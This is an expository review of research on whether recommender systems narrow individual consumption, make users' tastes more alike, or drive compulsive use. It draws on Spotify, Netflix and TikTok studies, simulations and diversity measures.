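The Gini coefficient measures how unequally consumption is divided among topics or items. It is the average difference between two shares, divided by twice the mean share. It is 0 if all shares are equal, and 0.45 for the four-topic reader. Researchers usually treat a lower Gini as more diversity, which can mislead if they calculate it only over things the person has consumed. If this reader dropped her three minor topics, her Gini would fall to 0 because only one topic would remain, and she would appear to have broadened her reading.

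None of these measures accounts for how similar the topics are. Someone who splits her reading evenly between football and rugby has an effective number of 2, and so does someone who splits it evenly between football and opera. The average distance between items distinguishes them. If football is 0.2 from rugby and 0.9 from opera, two stories drawn at random from each person's reading are on average 0.1 apart for the first person and 0.45 for the second. As with Wasserstein distance, someone has to decide how far apart the topics are.

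How topics are defined can even reverse the result. Suppose a reader used to split her clicks equally between football and politics, and now splits them equally among football, rugby, tennis and cricket. Her effective number of topics has risen from 2 to 4 if each sport counts as a separate topic, but fallen from 2 to 1 if all sport counts as one.

Measuring over a short period can also make people's consumption look much narrower than it is. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) analysed TikTok viewing histories donated by 100 users, with the videos sorted by content into 100 clusters. On a single day, a user's five most-watched clusters took up about half of their viewing time. Over about six months, the top five took up only 22%, because people's favourites changed from day to day. Some of that difference is due to chance, since whatever happens to come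 up most on a given day counts as that day's favourite.

### How interest and exposure can reinforce each other

The usual explanation for narrowing is a feedback loop. Someone clicks on a football story, the system shows her more football, and she becomes keener on it and clicks more. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies the two halves of this loop separately. It uses "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interest, and "filter bubble" for the system's limited selection of content.

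In their simplest model, a user's interest in an item changes each time she sees it:

μ_(t+1) = (1 + k) μ_t + b

μ_t is her interest after t showings, k is the strength of the feedback and b is a constant push. If k is 0.1 and b is 0, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after 10 showings and to 117 after 50. A dislike grows in the same way. But if k is between −2 and 0, her interest settles at −b/k, however often she sees the item. Someone who tires of a subject the more she likes it would behave like this.

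Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. They also prove that, in a version of their model that includes randomness, an interest eventually passes any limit if it always has some chance of rising further when it is above a certain level and of falling further when it is below that level. It may still come back. They prove that it won't if, in addition, each step is limited in size and the average push away from the middle doesn't fade at the extremes.

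In Jiang and colleagues' account, the recommender affects how fast a user's interests move to extremes, but the tendency comes from the user. They simulated a user who saw five items at a time from a pool of 100. Every system except random selection soon showed only the same five items. Random selection also drove interests to extremes, but far more slowly and without narrowing what the user saw. The best remedies were continual random exploration and a growing pool, because new items make it possible to limit how often anyone sees the same thing. However, a little randomness could make matters worse by helping the system discover the items in which interest grew fastest.

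Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this model treats items as independent, so a click on one football story doesn't help predict interest in the next. Their model uses matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers and multiplies the lists to get a score. The system is more likely to show items with higher scores. Crucially, they assume that seeing items reinforces the user's opinions, so she clicks more often than the system predicts on items with positive scores and less often on items with negative ones.

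For example, with the model's sensitivity setting at 0.5, a user clicks on a story 79% of the time when the system predicted 62%. If the system raises its prediction to 79%, her click rate rises to 85%. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, provided the items vary enough, the system and the user never reach a stable balance. The only balance point is complete indifference, and the slightest preference upsets it. In their simulations, the feed came to consist mostly of items matching the user's initial tastes. This happened faster if the system strongly favoured the items with the highest scores, and the effect was larger if the user was easily influenced.

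Both models therefore predict narrowing if exposure strengthens existing likes, boredom doesn't offset that effect, and the system keeps showing the same kind of item. They don't establish that people behave this way. Masood and colleagues found that TikTok users like the topics to change, which suggests boredom has some effect.

Kalimeris and colleagues also report a three-week experiment on Facebook, with about 37,000 users in each of two groups. It covered people for whom more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week probably contained borderline nudity. For one group, Facebook cut the scores of such videos to a tenth of their original value. These users saw fewer of them, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The system had evidently been showing them so much of this material that it reduced their engagement. But the experiment didn't measure users'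 tastes, so it cannot show whether the loop had strengthened their interest in the material or the system had overestimated it.

### The Spotify experiment

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment with 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home page offered each of them ten podcasts. One group got personalised suggestions from a neural network that used their music listening and demographic details. The other got the ten most popular podcasts among people of their gender, age group and country.

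Personalisation increased podcast streams on Spotify by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, individual listening was less varied in the personalised group. Average entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories was 11.5% lower, equivalent to listening evenly across roughly 1.7 categories instead of 1.9. Listeners in the personalised group also differed more from one another, by 6% on one measure.

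The drop in entropy may partly reflect who was listening. Personalisation led 36% more people to try podcasts, and someone who has only just tried one has had little chance to listen to a variety. When people who streamed nothing were included with an entropy of zero, average entropy rose by 21%. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed something in either group, and found a fall of 0.070, about the same as the raw difference. They had to assume that these people would listen in much the same way as people of similar age, gender and account age who would stream podcasts only with personalisation. That is a strong assumption, because people who would have tried podcasts anyway are probably keener on them.

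The category tags are another weakness, because podcast creators choose their own and the researchers divided each stream equally among a podcast's tags. Someone who streams a single podcast with four tags therefore has an effective number of 4. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the narrowing came from people choosing podcasts with fewer tags.

There was some evidence that personalisation affected what people sought out on their own. Entropy was 17.7% lower for streams that began on the home page and 3.3% lower for those that began elsewhere in the app, such as in search. However, people may have been returning to podcasts they had found on the home page. When the experiment ended and both groups got similar exposure to podcasts, the differences shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. This is evidence against a lasting change in taste, but the treatment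 was weak. The suggestions never changed in response to what people did, and they disappeared once someone had streamed or followed a podcast, so the experiment didn't test the feedback loop.

Holtz and colleagues cite two other experiments with different results. In one, by Claussen and colleagues, personalisation on a website narrowed individual consumption, including in sections that were not personalised. In the other, by Lee and Hosanagar, introducing a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher. The algorithms, settings and measures all differed, so personalisation may not have a single general effect.

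### What people see and what they choose

A system can show someone a narrower range of topics, she can choose a narrower range from what it shows her, or she can reach the point where she would choose a narrower range even from a neutral menu, which offers every topic equally. Only the third shows that she has changed.

Feeds can narrow without any change in the user's tastes. Researchers have shown this with bots, which have no tastes to change. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), 44.5% of the videos TikTok showed an account trained on cooking were about cooking, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* that the diversity of bots' feeds gradually declined.

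*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared real users' stated interests, the stories a mobile news app recommended to them, and the stories they clicked. The data covered 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks from the first half of 2026. The recommendations looked far more varied than the clicks. The largest category made up 37% of all recommendations but 69% of all clicks.

Much of the difference in individual users' entropy arose because they clicked on fewer stories than they were recommended. Five clicks made at random across ten equally common categories would cover only about four of them, while a longer list of recommendations may cover all ten. Park corrected for this by randomly sampling as many of each user's recommendations as the user had clicked stories. The average gap in entropy was 0.288 without the correction. With it, the gap was only 0.032 among people with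 at least five clicks, and close to zero among those with at least ten. But the HHI of people's clicks was still 0.082 higher than that of their recommendations.

The two results probably differ partly because Park divided entropy by its maximum for the number of categories present in each sample. This version measures how evenly the clicks are spread, but not how many categories they cover. Five clicks in five categories score 1, and five clicks split three to two between two categories score 0.97. The HHI of the same clicks rises from 0.20 to 0.52. The HHI gap is therefore better evidence that people chose more narrowly than their recommendations allowed.

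Even so, the recommender may have had little to do with it. Where a comparison was possible, only 11.3% of clicks were on stories in that day's recommendation list, and about 65% of all clicks came through headline sections. The app's front page, the day's events and the readers' own habits could all have contributed. The audit also had no control group and did not track diversity over time, so it does not show that anyone's reading became narrower.

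Asking people about their interests cannot replace a neutral menu. For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, but the figure was still 62% when Park randomly swapped the stated interests between users.

A person's consumption can also look narrow because the system is good at finding what they already like. Zielnicki and colleagues used their model of Netflix viewing to compare the probability that a person watches a title Netflix has recommended to them with the probability that an average person watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference was because Netflix picked people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42% was because those people responded more strongly to the recommendation than others would have, and only 7% came from the boost that a recommendation gives to any viewer. However, the model infers tastes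 from past viewing, which earlier recommendations may have influenced.

### Exploring and settling

People's consumption can narrow over time without a recommender's influence. Jiang and colleagues describe an early study by Nguyen and colleagues (2014), who found that the films MovieLens, a film site, recommended and those its users engaged with both became less varied over time. That study already raised the question of whether interests narrow naturally.

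In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm data, and varied how often people followed recommendations, from never to always. By the end, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had more evenly spread listening, as measured by the Gini coefficient. The effect on Amazon was weaker and depended on the algorithm. But within each group, consumption became steadily less even over time, so a researcher who tracked only one group could easily blame the recommender for the change.

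Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the feedback loop between users and recommender. But it occurred at every level of reliance they tested, including zero, where simulated users ignored the recommendations. The rule for independent choices probably explains much of the decline, because it gives users the same mix of options as the team's 2025 simulation, including many things they have already consumed. The weakness of the Gini coefficient described earlier also applies here. With one algorithm, Last.fm users' Gini fell mainly because they spread their listening differently among music they already knew, rather than exploring more.

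The strongest explanation for narrowing that doesn't involve personalisation is that new users explore and then settle on what they like. A new subscriber to a news site may try ten topics in her first week and, six months later, read only the four she likes best.

To test this explanation, an operator could randomly assign new readers to a personalised feed or a neutral one, so that both groups have used the site for the same length of time. Six months later, it would give both groups the same small menu, with equal numbers of stories on each topic, and compare equal numbers of clicks. Suppose new readers' choices from this menu have an effective number of 6. If it falls to 4 in both groups, people have settled, and personalisation has not changed how varied their tastes are. If it falls to 4 with the neutral feed and 2.5 with the personalised one, personalisation caused the further drop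 of 1.5.

The operator would have to check who had left, as in any such comparison. A personalised feed may also just help people find what they like sooner. In that case its users' consumption would narrow first and the others' would catch up, so the operator should repeat the test after a year or two. If the gap persists, personalisation has changed how narrow people's consumption ends up, not just how quickly it narrows.

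## Do recommenders make people's tastes more alike?

Collective diversity, the variety in what a whole population consumes, can fall while each person's own consumption becomes more varied. Holtz and colleagues illustrate this with four users and four pieces of content, A, B, C and D. At first, each user consumes only one piece, and no two users consume the same one. A recommender then leads all four to consume A and B. Each person now consumes two pieces instead of one, but the group as a whole consumes two instead of four. Someone who tracked only individual diversity would conclude that the recommender had broadened people's tastes.

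Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox. The opposite happened in the Spotify experiment, where listeners who got personalised suggestions each covered fewer podcast categories but differed more from one another. The difference between listeners grew by 14% for streams that began on the home page, where the suggestions appeared, and did not change significantly for streams that began elsewhere. Some of this growth follows from the narrowing, because a person who listens to one category is further from the average listener than a person who listens to three, even if the population's mix stays the same.

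### Variety within people and between them

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) separates the two kinds of diversity by placing every item on a numerical genre scale. Intra-user diversity is the variance of the genres one person consumes, averaged over everyone. Inter-user diversity is the variance of people's average genres. If everyone consumes the same number of items, the two add up to the variance of everything the population consumes.

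Suppose A, B, C and D are at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the scale. After the recommender arrives, inter-user diversity falls from 1.25 to 0 and intra-user diversity rises from 0 to 0.25, so the total falls from 1.25 to 0.25.

In Anwar and colleagues' simulation, users prefer items close to their favourite genre, but they also care about quality, which they can judge only roughly. Recommenders based on past consumption made users more alike by drawing them towards blockbusters, but had no significant effect on how varied each user's consumption was. A recommender that listed the most consumed items in each genre also made users more alike, but it broadened what each of them consumed. One that promoted niche items made users less alike and also broadened what each of them consumed. So a change in how alike users are does not determine how the variety of each user's consumption changes, or vice versa.

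Many studies measure similarity between users with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two people have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. It is 0 for any two of the four users at the start and 1 at the end. The index tends to rise as people consume more, even if their tastes don't change. If two people each pick 10 titles at random from a catalogue of 100, they will share about one of 19, an index of roughly 0.05. Once each has picked 50, they will share about 25 of 75, and the index will be about 0.33.

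The collective Gini coefficient measures how unequally total consumption is divided among the items in the catalogue. In the four-user example, it rises from 0 to 0.5. Some researchers instead sort items by popularity and track the shares of consumption that go to popular, middling and niche items. Neither measure compares users directly. If all four users divided their time equally among A, B, C and D, the collective Gini would be 0, even though they would all be consuming the same things.

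### Training on behaviour the system has influenced

A click on the top story reflects both the reader's taste and the story's position. If a site retrains its recommender on such clicks without allowing for position, the model will treat them as evidence of taste alone. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this problem algorithmic confounding. Suppose a model groups two readers because both clicked on the same football story. It shows them similar pages, so they click on some of the same stories, and by the next retraining their click records are more alike.

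Chaney and colleagues studied the effect in simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step. Every item had a fixed value to each user, and she knew most of that value in advance. At each step she chose one item she had not yet consumed, based on its value and its place in the list. She would choose the second item over the first only if it was worth at least about 1.7 times as much to her.

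Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender, based on popularity, item attributes, friends' choices and matrix factorisation, with a random one and an ideal one that ranked items by their true value to each user. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items when a system serves them well. The researchers therefore paired each user with the person the recommender represented as most similar to her, and measured how far the pair's Jaccard index exceeded its level under ideal recommendations.

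Recommenders trained only once made users slightly more alike, but similarity then returned to the ideal level. When retrained at every step, every recommender except the random one pushed similarity above the ideal level. Similarity kept growing with further retraining, but users did not get correspondingly more value from what they consumed. Users who got less value tended to be those whose behaviour had become most similar to their partner's.

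The users' preferences were fixed in this simulation, so their behaviour converged only because the system steered them towards the same items. Users' behaviour can therefore become more alike even when their tastes don't change.

The result for similar users depends heavily on how the pairs are chosen. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation and at first paired users by their true preferences instead of the recommender's representation of them, a difference of one line of code. With these pairs, matrix factorisation and the attribute-based recommender made users less alike than the ideal recommender did, and the ideal recommender made them far more alike than the random one did.

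The reversal makes sense because the two versions measure different things. Pairing users by the recommender's representation of them tests whether those it treats as similar behave alike. Pairing them by true preferences tests whether people with similar tastes end up with the same items, which is what good recommendations should achieve. Chaney and colleagues also compared users paired at random, and every recommender except the random one again made them more alike than the ideal one did. The criticism does not affect that result, which is more relevant to a whole population.

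### Simulated shoppers and listeners

The simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, introduced earlier, vary the adoption rate, the probability that a user takes a recommendation instead of choosing independently. In the 2025 version, based on Amazon purchases, raising the rate from 0 to 1 spread each customer's purchases more evenly with every recommender tested, lowering the individual Gini by 11% to 35%. Collective diversity usually declined, by as much as 28%.

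The extreme case was LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of links between customers and products. When everyone followed its recommendations, it offered only the 20 most popular items, and customers' similarity rose by 110%. As in the four-user example, a customer who spreads her purchases evenly over the same 20 items as everyone else has a low individual Gini. With NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate recommender in the test, similarity fell by 33%, and collective diversity at full adoption was about the same as with no recommendations.

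The effect on individual diversity came mostly from medium and heavy buyers, while the tenth of customers who bought the least hardly changed. Barlacchi and colleagues suggest that the recommenders had too little data on light buyers to help them.

The 2026 version added music listening on Last.fm, where recommenders had smaller effects than on Amazon. On the Amazon data, a recommender called SpectralCF raised the collective Gini from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 each more than doubled the similarity between customers. On Last.fm, the collective Gini changed little, and similarity rose by at most about 15%. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the data. After filtering, the Amazon set had 1,448 items for 1,021 customers, while Last.fm had 9,254 artists for 366 listeners, so any two listeners already had less in common.

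Popular items gained new buyers on Amazon, but on Last.fm they gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came from existing listeners. An operator who looked only at total plays could mistake the Last.fm pattern for convergence.

Accuracy tests run before the simulation may explain why some recommenders made customers so much more alike. SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR recommended only 2 to 7% of the Amazon catalogue, while the other five recommenders covered 39 to 71%. On Last.fm, DCN-V2 had the lowest coverage, at 7%, and again increased similarity the most. The pattern is loose, with only eight recommenders, but it fits the case of LightGCN. The recommenders that make people more alike seem to be those that personalise poorly, showing everyone the same few things.

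On the Amazon data, similarity also rose over the two simulated years at every adoption rate. This is weaker evidence about recommenders than the differences between adoption rates, because the simulation would make customers more alike without any recommendations. Their purchases accumulate, which tends to raise the Jaccard index, and even those who choose independently pick from a set that includes many popular items.

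### Better recommendations at Netflix

If poor personalisation makes people alike, better personalisation should have the opposite effect. The Netflix holdback of 8.56 million subscribers, which ran from February to April 2025, provides evidence. Aridor and colleagues divided titles into superstars (the most-watched 5%), a middle tail (the next 45%) and a long tail (the least-watched half). Subscribers who received 60 days of updates to the recommender were recommended fewer superstars and more middle-tail titles than subscribers who kept the old version. Their viewing shifted in the same direction. The long tail's share hardly changed.

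Aridor and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), calculated across all titles. This equals the probability that two plays drawn at random, with replacement, are of the same title. The HHI fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Subscribers with the updated recommender also played 1.2% more distinct titles. Individual and collective variety both increased, so there was no diversity paradox.

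Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which a recommender suggests a popular title when it has too little data to identify the one a viewer would like best. A better system can do more with the same data. Superstars gain little from the improvement because the system already recommends them to the people who like them. Long-tail titles gain little because their small audiences generate few clicks to learn from. Titles in the middle have enough viewers to learn from and many potential viewers whom the old system missed. The pattern in the data fits this account, though Aridor and colleagues do not expect it to hold for every market or at every stage of a recommender's development.

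The structural model of Netflix viewing allows comparisons with more distant alternatives. Zielnicki and colleagues used it to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its current recommender with a simpler one:

| Replacement | Engagement | HHI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
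| Matrix factorisation, as in 2015 | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Random recommendations would greatly reduce engagement and make viewing only slightly more diverse, partly because viewers could still search for what they wanted. The two other replacements would make viewing much more concentrated. In the popularity row, the direction of the change depends on the measure. The HHI, which depends mostly on the largest titles, would rise by 42.5%, while the Gini coefficient would fall slightly.

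Everyone who worked on the holdback study was a Netflix employee at the time. Five of the six researchers behind the structural model were employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor. The results suit Netflix, and outsiders cannot repeat either analysis without the company's data. However, the holdback is randomised and very large.

Neither study tests whether people's tastes changed. The holdback compares what two groups watched while they had different recommendations, with no later period in which both had the same ones. The structural model estimates tastes from viewing histories and then simulates different recommendations. If years of recommendations had already made subscribers' tastes more alike, that similarity would remain in the simulation with random recommendations. The small gain in diversity would then understate the system's influence,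 much as an experiment that switches a system off can miss effects that continue afterwards.

### More alike than under what?

The results look contradictory until they are sorted by the system that served as the comparison:

| Compared with | Evidence | Collective diversity with the personalised recommender |
|---|---|---|
| No recommender | Lee and Hosanagar's retail experiment | Lower |
| Simulated users who ignore recommendations | Barlacchi and colleagues | Usually lower on Amazon data, little changed on Last.fm |
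| Random recommendations | Zielnicki and colleagues | Slightly lower |
| Popular items | Holtz and colleagues, Zielnicki and colleagues | Higher |
| An older recommender | Aridor and colleagues, Zielnicki and colleagues | Higher |

Personalised recommenders mostly reduce collective diversity compared with no recommendations or random ones, and increase it compared with a popularity list or an older algorithm. The same system can do both. Suppose the probability that two random plays are of the same title is 1.0% when people choose for themselves, 1.4% with a personalised recommender and 2.0% with a list of hits. Viewing with the recommender is then 40% more concentrated than when people choose for themselves and 30% less concentrated than with the list, so a critic and the company can correctly report opposite effects by using different baselines.

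The right comparison depends on the decision. An engineer choosing between two versions needs the older version as a baseline. A regulator asking how the recommender has changed the culture needs to know what people would watch without it, which is harder to establish. Without a recommender, people would still consult bestseller lists, read reviews and copy their friends, all of which can also concentrate consumption. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment by Salganik and colleagues in which showing participants how popular songs were widened the gap between hits and failures, even without personal recommendations.

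The studies also cover different periods. The Spotify experiment lasted two weeks and never updated its suggestions, so it resembles the version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation in which the recommender was trained only once and the extra similarity soon faded. The Netflix experiment lasted 60 days, and the Barlacchi simulations cover two years with regular retraining. If similarity builds up over many rounds of retraining, the short experiments would miss most of it. The long-term evidence comes from simulations, whose results depend on rules the researchers wrote.

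Differences in measurement also make the results harder to compare. Holtz and colleagues note that earlier work usually measured how sales were distributed across products, while they measured categories. Two people who watch only crime series but share no titles are completely different by title and identical by genre. Winecoff and colleagues compared four simulations of filter bubbles and found that some defined homogenisation as a change within a person over time and others as a change between people. They recommend that researchers agree on a few core measures and include them in most simulation studies.

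### Alike in behaviour or in taste

If people using a recommender choose more similar items than a randomised holdback group does, that is good evidence that the system has led them to the same items. To find out whether it has also made their tastes more alike, an operator would have to give both groups the same choices. Suppose readers in each group pick five stories from the same 20, shown in random order. If two readers from the same group share 1.8 picks on average, whichever group they are in, the extra similarity came from the feed. If the average is 2.4 for readers with the personalised feed and 1.8 for the holdback, the feed's readers have become more alike in their tastes.

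Even this test would miss changes that reach both groups, for example when people in the holdback hear about a hit from friends. Chaney and colleagues also point out that companies such as Netflix and Amazon use data on what people consume to decide what to produce. If the recommender concentrates viewing on a few kinds of programme, the company may make more of them, and everyone will then choose from a more uniform catalogue. Comparing whole countries could reveal some of these changes, but not changes to a catalogue they share.

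A system can also change its users by making their tastes diverge. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender made left-wing users keener on left-wing articles and right-wing users keener on right-wing ones. Average similarity across the population would have fallen, while people on the same side could have become more alike. To detect such a split, an operator should measure similarity both between people with similar starting tastes and between people paired at random. The operator should fix the pairs before the experiment begins, because otherwise the recommender's grouping of users can affect the result, as it did in the simulation that Winecoff and colleagues rebuilt.

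## When is frequent return a sign of compulsion?

People may return to a system often because it is useful to them or because they cannot resist it. Someone who opens a video app fifteen times a day may be learning to cook from it, or may resolve every morning to open it less. Compulsive use involves a loss of control and harm, and a log of visits records neither. To identify it, an investigator needs a theory of how compulsive and satisfied users behave differently, or evidence from outside the log.

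### Sessions that outlast their value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl. A well-meaning host who takes the nearly empty bowl as a request for more could make matters worse.

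Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of her. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as her real ones. After each video, System 1 wants another with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, and she then watches the next one automatically. Otherwise System 2 decides whether to stay. System 2's own interest in the session survives each video with probability q. While it lasts, a video is worth v on average. Every video also costs W, the value of what she could have done instead. If T is the number of videos in a session and S is its net value to her, their averages are

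E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos she watches until System 2 would choose to stop. The second covers the extra ones she watches on impulse, which take up her time and give her nothing. If the net value would be negative, System 2 anticipates this and she does not open the app.

In this invented case, v is 1.5 and W is 1:

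| Content | p | q | Videos per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish still | 0.67 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Too moreish | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.86 | 7 | 3.5 |

An operator who sees only session lengths cannot distinguish the third row from the last, although the user gets seven times as much from the last. If the operator keeps making the content more moreish, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement peaks at the point where the user gets no net value. But if the more moreish videos are also worth more to System 2, engagement and net value can rise together for a while.

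*Recommendation and Temptation*, by Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), applies a similar distinction to which items people choose. The harm a tempting item does depends on what it displaces. Watching a decent documentary is better than aimless scrolling, but not better than revising for tomorrow's exam.

Neither model covers a compulsion to return. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, System 2 decides whether to open the app, so nobody visits against her better judgement. They note that moreishness is only part of addiction, because models of addictive substances also include how past consumption changes what a person later gets from consuming or abstaining.

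### What the timing of visits might reveal

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) models visits as influenced by both impulse and utility, and tries to separate the two by how long their effects last. It assumes that a session the user found worthwhile makes her more likely to return for a long time afterwards, while one that was merely gratifying has a brief effect.

They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events, as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks. A user's rate of visits at time t is

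λ(t) = μ + Σ [ a₁ β₁ e^(−β₁s) + a₂ β₂ e^(−β₂s) ]

Here μ is her background rate, the sum runs over all her earlier visits, and s is the time since each one. On average, a visit directly triggers a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through utility. β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade, and β₁ is assumed to be larger. In most of their simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If the unit of time is a day and a₁ equals a₂, the impulse effect starts out four times as strong as the utility effect, equals it after about 11 hours, and is a fifth as strong after a day.

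Both a₁ and a₂ depend on what the user saw during the visit, so the method can estimate two sets of tastes for her: one for content that precedes short bursts of visits, and one for content that precedes a lasting pattern of return. The operator then bases recommendations on the second set.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data will identify both sets of tastes. One condition is that what a user sees must not depend on when she visited before. This is hard for a recommender to meet, because it chooses content based on past behaviour. Another is that the two effects must fade at different rates. When the researchers made the rates equal in a simulation, their estimates of both sets of tastes had very large errors. That simulation used about a million sessions from one artificial user, which would take a real person 140 years at 20 sessions a day. They suggest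 pooling data from similar users, but they have not tried the method on real users.

If someone opens an app out of habit at every bus stop, regardless of what it shows her, her visits mostly add to the background rate and have little effect on the estimates. But if content that leaves her wanting more gradually builds a habit, its effect on her visits will fade slowly, and the method will count that effect as utility. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. They expect return to be a generally better guide to utility than engagement, because earlier studies found that utility and long-term retention tend to go together.

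### An experiment on habit and self-control

Social media seems to build lasting habits. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with two interventions. One temporarily paid people to use social media less, and the other let them set limits on their own future screen time. According to a 2026 policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, the experiment took place in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

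The payments continued to affect people's use after they ended. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit formation, in which using social media now increases use later. The reasoning is the same as in Google's post-period test, and here too a change in the person may not be the only cause. Someone who used Instagram less for a few weeks may also have given its recommender less new data, or found another way to spend her evenings.

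The limits substantially reduced use, which suggests self-control problems. A person who already used her phone exactly as much as she wanted would gain nothing from restricting herself. Other evidence from the experiment suggests that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems are responsible for 31% of the time people spend on social media. This estimate depends on the model. It also covers everything people do in these apps, including writing to friends, so it does not isolate the effect of recommendations.

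### Compulsive use in TikTok records

Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, tested how much a log alone can reveal. They surveyed 1,590 regular TikTok users in the United States, the United Kingdom and other European countries, then asked them to donate their viewing records.

The survey adapted the Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale, which has one question for each of six signs of addiction:

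- salience, or how much the activity occupies a person's thoughts
- tolerance, or needing more of it for the same effect
- mood modification, or using it to feel better
- relapse, or failing to cut down
- withdrawal, or feeling bad without it
- conflict, or letting it damage other parts of life

People answer from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). Yang and colleagues classed people as highly likely to be addicted if they answered 3 or above on at least four questions, or if they agreed with the statement "I consider myself addicted to TikTok". This group made up 27% of the sample (436 people) and 39% of those aged 18 to 24. Another 487 people gave two or three such answers and were classed as moderately likely to be addicted, and 667 were classed as less likely.

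Only 107 people donated usable records, which contained 4.2 million video views. Thirty-nine of the donors were in the highly likely group. They watched for an average of 1 hour 27 minutes a day, compared with 1 hour 2 minutes in the moderate group and 50 minutes in the less likely group. They also did more of their viewing at night.

Sessions averaged about eight minutes in all three groups, where a gap of more than about three minutes ended a session. But the highly likely and moderate groups returned every four to five hours on average, while the less likely group returned every nine.

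These results fit poorly with both theories. Moreishness should lengthen sessions, but the people with the most signs of addiction had more frequent sessions of ordinary length. They also kept returning over the months on record, so persistent return is weak evidence that an app is good for someone. Frequent return also doesn't indicate how severe the problem is, since the moderate group came back about as often as the highly likely group.

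The groups did not differ significantly in how often they watched videos to the end, how often they liked or shared them, or how much of their viewing was of cheerful videos. Age may account for some of the differences that did appear, because 17 of the 39 people in the highly likely group were under 25, compared with 12 of the other 68. The study also did not compare TikTok with another feed. People prone to compulsive use may seek out TikTok, so the results do not show that its recommender made anyone compulsive.

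### How many people a classifier would miss

Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to identify the highly likely group from four features: daily viewing time, videos per session, time between sessions, and the number of cheerful videos watched. They tested each classifier on people who were not in its training data. The best one, a small neural network, correctly flagged 18 of the 39 people in the group (a recall of 0.46). It also wrongly flagged 9 of the other 68, so two-thirds of the people it flagged were in the group (a precision of 0.67). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.55. With viewing time alone, the F1 score fell to 0.48.

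To see what an F1 of 0.55 means in practice, suppose an operator screens 1,000 users, of whom 270 are affected. The simplest way to reach that score is for precision and recall both to be 0.55. The table also shows what happens if the classifier makes errors at the rates it did in the study:

| Error rates | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall both 0.55 | 149 | 121 | 121 |
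| As in the study | 124 | 146 | 95 |

In the second row, precision drops from 0.67 to about 0.57 because affected people make up 27% of these users but were 36% of the donors. Both rows are better than chance, since flagging 270 people at random would find only about 73 who were affected. But an operator who restricted every flagged account would restrict many people who had no problem and miss about half of those who did.

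A platform could probably do better, because it has far more data than four averages per person. Yang and colleagues suspect the most important missing information is social. Hours spent making dance videos with friends may be less of a problem than hours spent scrolling to avoid meeting people.

### Habit or addiction?

A common objection to figures like 27% is that many users call a habit an addiction. Opening an app without thinking is a habit, and it becomes an addiction only if the person struggles to stop and the use harms them.

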